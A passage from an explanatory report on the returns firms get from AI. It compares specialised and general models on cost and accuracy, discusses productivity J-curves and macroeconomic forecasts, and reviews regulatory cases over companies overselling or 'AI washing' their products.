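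The stronger challenge to trees now comes from other specialised models. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a model trained on millions of artificial tables. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the best earlier methods tuned for four hours. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a wider comparison, found that boosted trees remained competitive, foundation models like TabPFN did best on smaller datasets, and other neural networks had caught up when given enough computing time. TabPFN is specialised for tabular data, but a bank and a hospital can use the same model.

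In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three forecasting systems built around a language model and either removed the model or replaced it with a simple component. The forecasts usually got no worse, and often improved.

These experiments used language models much weaker than those of late 2026. But a better general model does not necessarily replace the trees, because it can work as a coding agent that writes and runs the program to train them. This saves the data scientist time, but the specialised model still makes the predictions.

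Cost and speed also favour specialised tools. Suppose a bank scores five million payments a day with a general model, using 500 input tokens and ten output tokens for each. At the October 2026 price of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, that would cost about $11,000 a day, or $4 million a year. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, which lists these prices, also reports that Argon took an average of 12.6 seconds to answer legal questions, which is too long to keep a shop customer waiting for a card payment.

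### What a small model saves

For text, the specialised alternative is often a small language model that a firm fine-tunes, or trains further, on examples of its own task. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 310 small models and reported that they beat GPT-4 by ten points on average across 31 tasks. The researchers worked for Predibase, which sold fine-tuning services, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best general models.

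Medical results since then are mixed. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, a family of small medical models from Google. Larger models often scored higher, but MedGemma beat much larger general models on some medical images, and the smallest version's computing cost was one five-hundredth of the most expensive rival's. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version often came second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers warn that this does not prove medical training is useless, because the models also differed in age, size and design.

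The choice for a business depends on volume. Suppose an insurer sorts incoming letters into categories, and each letter takes 3,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. The prices for the two general models below are October 2026 prices from Vals. The small model is assumed to cost $0.20 per million tokens, plus $40,000 a year for labelling examples, training and retesting.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Fine-tuned small model |
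|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $10 and $50 | $4 and $20 | $0.20 and $0.20 |
| Cost per letter | 4.0 cents | 1.6 cents | 0.06 cents |
| Letters a year before the small model is cheaper | 1.0 million | 2.6 million | |

The small model costs 96% less per letter than Argon, yet an insurer with half a million letters a year would lose money by switching to it. Moving from Fable 5 to Argon would achieve about 60% of the possible saving per letter without any training. The insurer might lose very little accuracy, since Fable 5 and Argon scored 88.6% and 88.3% on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks.

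A small difference in accuracy can outweigh the difference in price. If each misfiled letter costs $2 to correct, a small model that is wrong one percentage point more often than Argon adds two cents per letter in corrections, more than the 1.5 cents it saves. If the small model is right one point more often, it pays for itself at about 1.1 million letters a year instead of 2.6 million. The insurer should therefore measure accuracy on its own letters before it compares token prices.

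The table leaves out the tokens that many models use to reason before they answer, which suppliers also charge for. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* shows how large the bill can be. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model on its immigration law questions in October 2026, scored 75% at an average cost of $2.11 per test. That is far more than the cost of sorting a letter, but only as much as a lawyer who charges $300 an hour earns in about 25 seconds. For work like this, the lawyer's time spent checking the answer matters much more than the model's price.

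In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, NVIDIA researchers Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for small models. They argue that most of an agent's work consists of narrow, repetitive steps, such as filling in a form or choosing a tool. They propose that firms record these steps, group similar ones and fine-tune a small model for each group, keeping a large model for the rest. They estimate that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the model calls in three open-source agents.

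This position paper comes from a company that sells AI chips and publishes small models, and its estimates are judgements rather than results from working systems. The economic argument is still sound for an agent that repeats the same step millions of times, but it is weaker at lower volumes, because a cost like the insurer's $40,000 would recur for every group of steps.

### Freelance projects and the breadth of general agents

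Most of these comparisons used tasks that already had a specialised tool. Much paid work has no such tool, so a general agent competes only with people. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do that work, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

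When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched a professional on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2, a general agent, did so on 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each did so on about 21%.

The score is not an ROI, because it leaves out what the agent costs, what the client spends on checking and what happens to the failed projects. An invented agency shows the difference. It normally pays freelancers $200 per project, and now tries an agent on each one first. If s is the agent's success rate and c is the full cost of each attempt, including the time to check it, then:

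ROI = (s × $200 − c) / c

If c is $50, a success rate of 41.3% gives an ROI of 65%, and a success rate of 21% gives minus 16%. At 2.5%, the agency would break even only if briefing the agent, running it and checking the result cost $5 in total. The formula also holds only if the agency recognises bad work every time. If it sends a client a failed project that looked finished, it may lose far more than $200.

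As with GitHub's rewrite, the $200 is a saving only if the agency would otherwise have paid someone to do the project.

### Where the advantage comes from

The results differ by type of task more than by industry.

| Type of task | Better performer | Newest direct test | Likely source of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions from large tables | Specialised models | 2025 | The model |
| Sorting or extracting text at very high volume | Often small fine-tuned models, on cost | 2024, and the worked example at 2026 prices | The model's size |
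| Looking up law or medical evidence with references | Specialised products, by a small or disputed margin | 2025 (law), 2026 (medicine) | Data, search and the form of the answer |
| Legal analysis and drafting | A general model, on quality | Models from 2024 | The model |
| Varied projects with no dedicated tool | General agents, by default | 2026 | Breadth |

In work with text, a better model rarely stays ahead for long. The maker of a specialised product can keep up by replacing the model inside it, though it may be slow to do so. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested Doctorina, a medical product that ran on o3, GPT-5 and smaller OpenAI models, all at least a year old when the study appeared. A buyer who compares such a product with the newest chatbot is partly comparing older general models with a newer one.

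Licensed data can protect a product for longer. A general assistant can't cite a legal commentary it isn't licensed to access, however well it reasons. But Vals AI found that specialised tools scored only six points higher on sources, in a test where public documents often contained the answers. The advantage should be larger where the best sources are private, and a firm can test this by counting how many of its recent questions needed private sources.

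Workflow covers everything that makes a tool quicker to use, such as ready-made prompts and references a doctor can open with one click. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who spoke to Spichak, prefers OpenEvidence partly because its layout suits clinicians. Tests that send each question as a single prompt, without the tool's layout, can't measure this benefit. Easier use may be the main reason to buy a product whose answers are no more accurate than a chatbot's.

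Liability cover is a supplier's promise to pay for some of the damage its tool causes, and it can justify a higher price even when two tools make the same errors. None of the tests measured it, so a buyer has to check the contract for it. Liability cover doesn't remove a professional's duties. *Commit or Abstain?* describes an October 2026 case in which a federal court reviewed filings whose author had used propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

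Buyers can sometimes get a specialised tool's data while still using a general model. Midpage, one of the three legal products in the Vals comparison, also works inside ChatGPT. A law firm could ask ChatGPT the same questions with and without Midpage to see how much the legal library improves the answers.

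## Delay, reorganisation and bottlenecks as explanations of the gap

Another explanation for the gap is that most firms bought a reasonable kind of AI but are still early in using it. On this view, both general chatbots and specialised tools such as fraud scorers earn little until a firm has retrained its staff and reorganised its work. The American factory data are consistent with this, since even AI built for a single job lowered productivity at first. But it is hard to tell from the first few years of results whether a firm's AI will eventually be profitable.

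### General purpose technologies

The idea of delay comes from research on what economists call general purpose technologies, a few inventions such as steam power and electricity that changed whole economies. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in a research brief on *The Productivity J-Curve*, credit Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) with identifying three features of these technologies: they spread widely, keep improving, and lead people to invent other things that make them more useful.

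Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electricity. Light bulbs made workplaces more productive, but the direct gain ended once every workplace had them. The dynamo had longer-lasting effects because factory owners could reorganise around it. Older factories used belts to carry power from a steam engine to each machine. Replacing the belts with wires and electric motors saved energy straight away in all but the simplest factories. Owners then gained more by adopting less centralised layouts, which belts had made impractical.

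Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has all three features of a general purpose technology. They also warn that it may matter no more than earlier advances in computing. The distinction matters less to a single buyer, since a shop could earn a good return on light bulbs even though their effect on national growth faded.

### How measured productivity can fall and then rise

The productivity J-curve is partly a fault in the statistics. Syverson, who developed the theory with two colleagues, compares two uses of staff time in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Accountants record a new asset when employees build an office, but they record only the employees' pay when the same people redesign the company to use AI well, even if the new design is just as valuable.

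Suppose a firm uses $10 million of labour and equipment a year to produce $10 million of output. In year 2 it moves $1 million of staff time from production to redesigning its work. In year 3 those staff go back to production, and the new design adds $600,000 of output. The design is now also an input, like a machine, and using it costs $250,000 that year in depreciation and the return the money spent on it could have earned elsewhere.

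| | Measured output / inputs | Measured productivity | Output / inputs, counting the design | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10m / $10m | 1.00 | $10m / $10m | 1.00 |
| Year 2 | $9m / $10m | 0.90 | $10m / $10m | 1.00 |
| Year 3 | $10.6m / $10m | 1.06 | $10.6m / $10.25m | 1.03 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises to 6% above its starting level. True productivity never falls and ends about 3% higher. The measured figure is too low in year 2 because it leaves the design out of output, and too high in year 3 because it leaves the design out of inputs.

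This assumes the design is worth the $1 million it cost. If it is worth only $300,000, true productivity in year 2 is 0.93, so seven points of the ten-point fall are a real loss. Economists call this loss an adjustment cost. It includes production lost to confusion, mistakes and abandoned projects. McElheran and colleagues found losses of this kind in the factories they studied.

Better statistics would correct the first problem but not the second. The two differ in whether the firm got anything of value for its $1 million, but it has spent the money in both cases, so neither correction changes its ROI.

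The mismeasurement can be large. In the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted American data for unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software. Their estimate of total factor productivity (TFP) at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. The 2018 working paper described the equivalent effects for AI as "small but growing".

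Syverson adds that the period of understatement can last well over a decade, which makes the theory hard to refute. If weak productivity is compatible with eventual success for ten years, three weak years are not evidence for or against AI.

### Adding AI at one point or redesigning the system

In their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish two ways of using AI. With a point solution, a firm improves one step and leaves the rest unchanged. With a system solution, it also changes the steps that depend on it. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor had a point solution, while an owner who rebuilt the factory around many small motors had a system solution.

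A shop that buys a better demand forecast has the same choice. It can use the forecast to place its usual monthly order, or it can start ordering daily, agree new terms with suppliers and give up half of its warehouse. The second plan may be worth far more, but it takes longer and depends on people outside the shop.

Most single-job deployments are point solutions, because firms fit them into existing workflows. Narrow tools may therefore pay off sooner but return less. Suppose a point solution costs $100,000, is ready after three months and then saves $200,000 a year, while a system solution costs $2 million, takes two years and then saves $1.5 million a year.

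| | Point solution | System solution |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain after two years | $250,000 | −$2 million |
| Net gain after five years | $850,000 | $2.5 million |
| ROI after five years | 850% | 125% |

A survey after two years would show the narrow tool as a success and the redesign as a failure. After five years, the redesign has earned almost three times as much as the tool, although its ROI is still lower. But if the redesign has a 50% chance of saving nothing, its expected five-year gain falls to $250,000, and the firm should prefer the narrow tool.

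General assistants can be point solutions too, as Copilot was in the Microsoft trial, where it reduced time spent on email but not in meetings. So a firm that replaces its assistant with several narrow tools may not change how its departments work together. Sometimes the redesign is small, like the change to the two-reader rule that made AI breast screening cheaper in the Swedish cost model.

### The limit set by the other steps

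Even a perfect tool for one step can speed up a whole job only so much. If the step takes a share f of the total time, and AI makes it s times as fast, the new total as a share of the old one is:

new time = (1 − f) + f / s

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of 1 divided by the new total time, expressed as a fraction of the old. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a piece of software, and AI doubles the speed of coding. The new time is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the old, and 1 / 0.85 is about 1.18, so delivery is about 18% faster.

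| Speed of coding | Total time | Increase in delivery speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 85% | 18% |
| 5 times as fast | 76% | 32% |
| 10 times as fast | 73% | 37% |
| Instant | 70% | 43% |

If a tool reduced coding time to zero, 70% of the work would still remain. A weaker tool that made every step 20% faster would speed up delivery more than one that doubled the speed of coding. This is another argument for general assistants where work is spread over many steps.

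The formula can be too optimistic because it assumes that the other steps take as long as before. At the software company that doubled its code changes, each reviewer had twice as many to handle. If review takes 20% of delivery time and grows by half, the total in the first row rises from 85% to 95% of the original time, so delivery takes only 5% less time than before.

The same formula also allows very large gains. In a rewrite like Bun's, nobody has to work out what customers want, so coding and testing might be 95% of the job. Making that part 20 times as fast would make the whole job about ten times as fast.

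Bottlenecks outside the firm can matter even more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They argue that AI is a transformative general purpose technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. They reject both the view that a superintelligent AI would easily remove such obstacles and the view that current rules and professions are fixed, and they want to know which trials and approvals could safely be faster.

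This position fits the evidence from firms well, since AI improved greatly between 2025 and 2026 while the share of McKinsey's respondents reporting an effect on profit hardly moved. It is less certain to hold in future, because AI can do some of the work that causes bottlenecks, such as code review, and the software company had already moved much of its reviewing to automated tools.

### Forecasts for the whole economy

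Economists who forecast AI's effect on a country disagree widely. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, is one of the lowest. As Agyekum (2026) explains in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Acemoglu combined the share of tasks exposed to AI with evidence on how much it saves:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving on that work

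Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 5% of work within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of that work by about 14%. These assumptions give a gain of at most 0.66% over the whole decade.

Goldman Sachs, by contrast, predicted in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Papers in the American Economic Association's conference session *AI and Productivity* (2026) give two more forecasts.

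| Forecast | What it measures | Predicted gain | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | At most 0.66% in ten years | 0.7% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief (OECD) | TFP | 0.3 to 0.9 points a year | 3% to 9% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | US labour productivity | Up to 1 point a year | 10% |
| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity | About 1.5 points a year | 16% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, and Goldman Sachs's ten years begin only once AI is in wide use. But Filippucci and colleagues built on Acemoglu's method and still got a gain at least four times as large, so much of the disagreement is about how much work AI will affect and how much it will save. Acemoglu's 5% looks low now that agents can rewrite large programs, although it counts only work where using AI is profitable.

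### American productivity since 2019

Productivity growth in the United States has picked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so this is closer to a return to normal than to a boom. Figures for a single quarter are too unstable to support conclusions. For example, the Bureau first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then revised this to 4.9%.

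The timing suggests that AI did not start the pickup. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that most of it began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, gives AI slightly more credit. The Chinese-language article *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng Difan, 2026) quotes his estimate that AI may have contributed about 0.5 percentage points in total to productivity growth of about 14% since 2019.

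Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes a different cause in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom*. He argues that firms kept more staff than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since let their workforces shrink relative to output, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Industries that had held on to the most staff later had the sharpest slowdown in hours worked. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted that slowdown or which industries' productivity accelerated.

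Luck's detailed industry data end in 2024, before most firms had agents, so they can't rule out a more recent effect. His explanation can also account for only a temporary rise in productivity growth, because firms can shed surplus staff only once. If productivity keeps growing at over 2% a year when hiring recovers, hoarded labour will be a much weaker explanation.

Other comparisons between industries are more favourable to AI but not decisive. Syverson found that sectors with more AI use had a larger increase in their contribution to productivity growth, though chance could explain the pattern. The correlation more than doubled when Syverson excluded retail, which improved a lot while using little AI, but Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that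 AI raised productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

The clearest sign is in the information sector, which includes software and data processing. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector uses AI heavily and also sells it. Carollo and colleagues note that AI model developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the growth may therefore come from other firms' spending on AI, which is a cost to those firms, not a return.

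Goldman Sachs's own analysts have since found gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but none across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). AI probably added very little before 2025, but it may be adding something now, mainly in industries that make or use a lot of software.

### Lower returns at banks that mentioned AI

One study appears to have measured American banks at the bottom of the J-curve. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, reports that adopting generative AI cut the banks' return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' funds) by 4.28 percentage points. Smaller banks lost 5.17 points and larger ones 1.29. Kikuchi interprets this as the cost of installing AI before its benefits arrive.

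The paper describes data on 809 banks, but this estimate compares just 10 adopters with 36 other banks. The split by size uses six small adopters and four large ones. Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter from the first quarter, in 2023 or later, in which it mentioned AI in a regulatory filing. The search terms included "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", which need not involve generative AI. A bank can also mention ChatGPT as a risk without using it.

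The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The average return on equity in the data was 10.8%, so a fall of 4.28 points would remove about 40% of a typical bank's profit. Few banks can have spent close to that much on generative AI in its first years.

Kikuchi used synthetic difference-in-differences. This method gives more weight to the non-adopting banks whose earlier results best match those of the adopters, then uses their later results to estimate how the adopters would have done without AI. It works only if nothing else affected the two groups differently. Kikuchi treats the release of ChatGPT as an outside shock, but ChatGPT became available to every bank at once, and each bank chose whether to adopt it. In early 2023, rising interest rates and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank also hit some banks much harder than others, which the paper does not discuss.

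The paper's quarter-by-quarter results contradict its main finding. Adopters' returns were already falling relative to other banks' returns before the adopters first mentioned AI, and improved in the quarter when they did. If installing AI had caused the loss, the fall should have come afterwards. Kikuchi suggests banks were already paying for preparations, but most could hardly have been preparing for generative AI before ChatGPT existed. A second method in the paper, which accounts for links between similar banks, gives a gain of 0.42 points instead of a loss. Kikuchi attributes that gain to stronger banks being more likely to adopt AI.

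Some banks probably did lose money on early AI projects. This study can't show how many did or how much they lost, and it should not count as evidence for the J-curve.

### Telling "not yet" from "not at all"

Agyekum's framework makes the difference between a late return and no return easier to state. In simplified form:

gain today = long-run gain × share of that gain that has arrived

Suppose firms using AI are 0.3% more productive than they would otherwise be. That could be the full gain, or a tenth of an eventual 3% gain. Researchers can't tell which from a survey taken at a single moment, however carefully they choose the firms. If they follow the same firms for several years, they should see the gain stay flat in the first case and keep rising in the second.

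The researchers would also have to keep following firms that gave up on AI, or the average would rise as they dropped out. They should compare early and later adopters at the same number of years after adoption, since early adopters may have been the firms best suited to AI. Agyekum has tested methods for this on 20,000 simulated firms and plans to apply them to Canadian business records. The timing is good because the share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

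Averages can also hide gains at some firms and losses at others. Furman divides firms into those that AI is making less productive for now, the majority that hardly use it, and perhaps 10% that have learned to use it and gained a lot. If Furman is right, some of the firms that are now less productive should join that 10% as they learn. If the same 10% are still the only firms with large gains in 2029, delay alone probably does not explain why most of the others lack them.

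An experiment could test the reorganisation argument directly. A bank could give the same AI to 100 similar branches and redesign the work in a random half of them. If poor organisation holds back returns, the redesigned branches should, after some delay, see higher returns than the others. If they do no better, the bank should look for another explanation, such as an unsuitable tool or a task that was never worth much.

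National figures are a weaker test. Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, an economist who expects slower growth, have a $400 bet on how fast productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Brynjolfsson could win even if the growth came entirely from firms cutting surplus staff. The Federal Reserve (2026) has proposed tracking whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or spread to jobs and productivity. Building data centres raises national output even if the firms that rent them gain nothing. Faster growth in sectors that buy AI but don't sell it, such as insurance or wholesale trade, would be better evidence of a return.

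A firm can't wait a decade to find out whether its returns are only delayed, but before it starts it can set a date by which it expects the cost of each finished piece of work, including checking, to have fallen. Costs may still be high at that date because staff are learning or because another department is holding up the work. Both problems should ease once the firm acts on them. If the cost has still not fallen after the firm has trained its staff and removed the hold-up, delay is no longer a good reason to keep paying.

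## How AI is oversold to corporate buyers

Some returns are late, but others were never likely because the firm expected too much when it bought the AI. Overselling means leading a buyer to expect more from a product than the evidence supports. A seller can do this by making false claims about what the product does, or by making true statements that present only the favourable evidence.

Buyers can be disappointed even when no one has deceived them. A forecast can be sincere but wrong, as when managers told McKinsey in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforces within a year. Buyers also mislead themselves, for example by multiplying hours saved by an hourly wage and treating the result as profit, which the vendor never promised.

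The remedy depends on the cause. Regulators can punish false claims, and a contract can make the vendor share the cost of a wrong forecast, but neither protects a buyer who ignored good evidence.

### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Suppose a firm is choosing among ten AI projects, each of which would really return 10%. Its analysts don't know this. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so about a third of them miss by more than that. The firm picks the project with the highest estimate, which will on average be:

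10% + 1.54 × 20% ≈ 41%

The 1.54 is the average maximum of ten random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The firm expects 41% and gets 10%, although nobody misled it and the estimates had no bias. This happens because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the project whose return was overestimated the most.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which grows with the number of projects compared. In the same example, the best of three projects would have an estimated return of about 27%, and the best of a hundred about 60%. A firm that runs ten pilots and extends the most successful one should therefore expect weaker results afterwards, even if the wider rollout goes perfectly. This may explain part of the fall in returns that IBM reported when companies extended their pilots.

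The example is extreme because all ten projects are equally good. When some projects are much better than others, the winner is more often the best project. In a 2007 correction to some of their simulation results, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

They recommend adjusting each estimate towards the average before comparing projects:

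adjusted estimate = average return + w × (estimate − average return)

The weight w is the variance of the true returns divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the true returns have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have one of 20, w is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and an estimate of 41% becomes about 16%. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, w is 0.8 and the same estimate becomes 35%.

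Returns from single-job deployments are easier to estimate, so a firm can take a high estimate more seriously. This advantage doesn't depend on how well the AI works. The firm still needs to adjust the estimate towards a realistic average, which should include its failed projects.

### Microsoft's claims about Copilot

The best-documented dispute over productivity claims concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general assistant. The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body set up by the American advertising industry, reviewed Microsoft's website claims for the product on its own initiative and closed the case in May 2025 (National Advertising Division, 2025). The NAD's decisions are not legally binding.

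Microsoft advertised that the share of Copilot users who "say they are more productive" grew from 67% after six weeks to 70% after ten and 75% later. The figures came from a survey of 885 people who used Copilot at work. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the tool's benefits on a five-point scale, and Microsoft's researchers grouped them by how long they had used it.

NAD accepted that the survey showed respondents felt more productive, but objected that the exact percentages and time periods made the claim look like an objective result, even with the word "say" in it. Respondents also knew that Copilot was meant to make them more productive, which could have influenced their answers. Microsoft argued that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. That is a reasonable explanation of why perception matters to Microsoft, but it is not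 evidence of how much work people finished. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The percentages could also have risen without anyone becoming more productive if the three groups were different people, a possibility NAD did not discuss. Suppose 100 people start using Copilot and 67 of them feel more productive. If 11 of the other 33 stop using it before the tenth week, 67 of the remaining 89 users feel more productive, which is 75%.

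NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. During the inquiry, Microsoft also permanently withdrew five other claims, including that users wrote a first draft 43% faster and that Copilot had a projected three-year ROI of 112% to 457%. Microsoft said it had removed them in the ordinary course of business, and NAD did not judge whether they were true. Forrester later estimated an ROI of 116% for its imaginary company, near the bottom of that range.

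NAD agreed that Microsoft's Copilot could summarise and draft documents as advertised. It found that undisclosed limits, such as about 3,000 words for rewriting a text, did not affect how customers used the product, because few reached them. But it wanted Microsoft to disclose more clearly that Business Chat, a chatbot sold under the same Copilot name, could write text for a document or slides but could not create the file. Users had to copy the text across themselves.

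Microsoft also pointed out that its corporate customers typically spent about nine months in the sales process and could ask questions throughout. NAD replied that later answers cannot correct a misleading advertisement that drew the customer in. Microsoft said it disagreed with NAD's conclusions about its phrasing and implied claims but would follow the recommendations.

The dispute was over whether Microsoft's evidence matched its claim, and NAD did not accuse Microsoft of inventing anything. Trials have since shown that Copilot saves some people time on email. But the problem is common. According to Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, the faults NAD keeps finding in AI advertising include productivity claims based on users' perceptions, demonstrations that make a product look more capable than it consistently is, and features advertised as available before their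 release.

### Legal cases over AI washing

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about what AI a company uses or what that AI can do. Most of the cases described here were brought by two American agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and small businesses from deceptive selling.

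The first enforcement actions over AI washing came in March 2024, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* (2024). The SEC (2024) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with claiming to use AI in ways they did not. Together they paid $400,000. The table lists the status of this case and some later ones.

| Company and agency | Claim at issue | What the agency found or alleged | Status |
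|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC) | They used AI in investing | They did not use it as they said | Settled, 2024 |
| Presto (SEC) | Its AI eliminated human order taking | People processed most orders | Settled, 2025 |
| Nate's founder (SEC and prosecutors) | AI completed online purchases | Workers completed them by hand | Charged in April 2025; pleaded not guilty |
| Air AI (FTC) | Buyers would earn large sums or get refunds | The promises were false | Settled, 2026 |
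| iLearningEngines' former chiefs (prosecutors) | The company had real customers and revenue | They had invented virtually all of both | Indicted, April 2026 |
| GenesisAI (SEC) | Revenue could reach $250 million, and customers were waiting | The forecast had no basis, and there was no waiting list | Settled, August 2026, subject to court approval |
| Cox Media Group (FTC) | AI found buyers from overheard conversations | It resold email lists | Settled, August 2026 |

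The settled cases did not go to trial, so no court tested the evidence. Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and GenesisAI and Cox did not admit wrongdoing. The criminal charges are allegations. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, pleaded not guilty in December 2025.

Cox sold a specialised product to businesses, so its case is the closest to ordinary corporate buying. From 2023 it offered small businesses a marketing service called Active Listening. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, Cox said AI could use conversations near phones and televisions to identify someone within 10 or 20 miles who needed, for example, a plumber. Cox wrote on its website that this "may seem like black magic" but was AI.

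The FTC says the service used no voice data. Cox was reselling lists of email addresses from data brokers at a large markup, and most of the people on them lived nowhere near the customer. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that Cox and two marketing firms will pay $930,000 to help refund customers. Cox said it had relied on materials from an outside vendor. Fleischaker notes that the FTC has begun to bring charges against such vendors too, and that many of its recent AI-washing cases involve claims made to other businesses.

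Buyers can often test a claim about results more easily than a claim about how the AI works. A customer of Cox, for example, could have checked how many people on a list lived within 20 miles, but could not easily have inspected the company's technology.

### What counted as automated at Presto

Presto's AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants was also a specialised product. The company's claims about it show how a measure of success can mislead. The SEC (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025) found that Presto had reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Investors could reasonably conclude that the AI handled at least 95 orders in 100 by itself.

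Presto counted only intervention by restaurant staff. The first version of its own technology turned speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In January 2023 one executive complained internally that investors were not being told that "AI is doing NONE of the work". In June 2023 Presto began piloting a more advanced version, which still needed people to enter about 70% of orders.

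The system might still have been a good purchase for a restaurant, since the restaurant's own staff had fewer orders to take. But much of the saving would have come from moving the work to people abroad rather than from automation. A buyer who expected the price to fall as the software improved would not have realised that it was paying partly for their labour.

Presto also had a reason to overstate its automation. It was going public and wanted investors to see it as a fast-growing AI company rather than a maker of restaurant tablets. The SEC imposed no fine, taking into account Presto's poor finances, its cooperation and the corrections it had made.

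### Limits of the legal record

The number of AI-washing cases is a poor measure of how often corporate buyers are misled. Several of the SEC's cases concern investors, who may have been deceived about a company whose customers were satisfied. The FTC's best-known campaign, Operation AI Comply, covers many different practices. Of the five cases the FTC announced when it launched the campaign in September 2024, three concerned schemes that promised people income from online shops.

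A fourth action, against the writing tool Rytr, concerned software that could generate fake reviews rather than overselling. BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* reports that the FTC later reversed one of its actions; this was the Rytr case. The fifth, against the "robot lawyer" DoNotPay, did concern overselling. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot matched a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

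Buyers also rarely recover all their losses through legal action. The FTC (2025) alleged that some customers of Air AI, many of them small-business owners, lost as much as $250,000. The settlement the FTC announced in March 2026 includes an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators owe only $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount.

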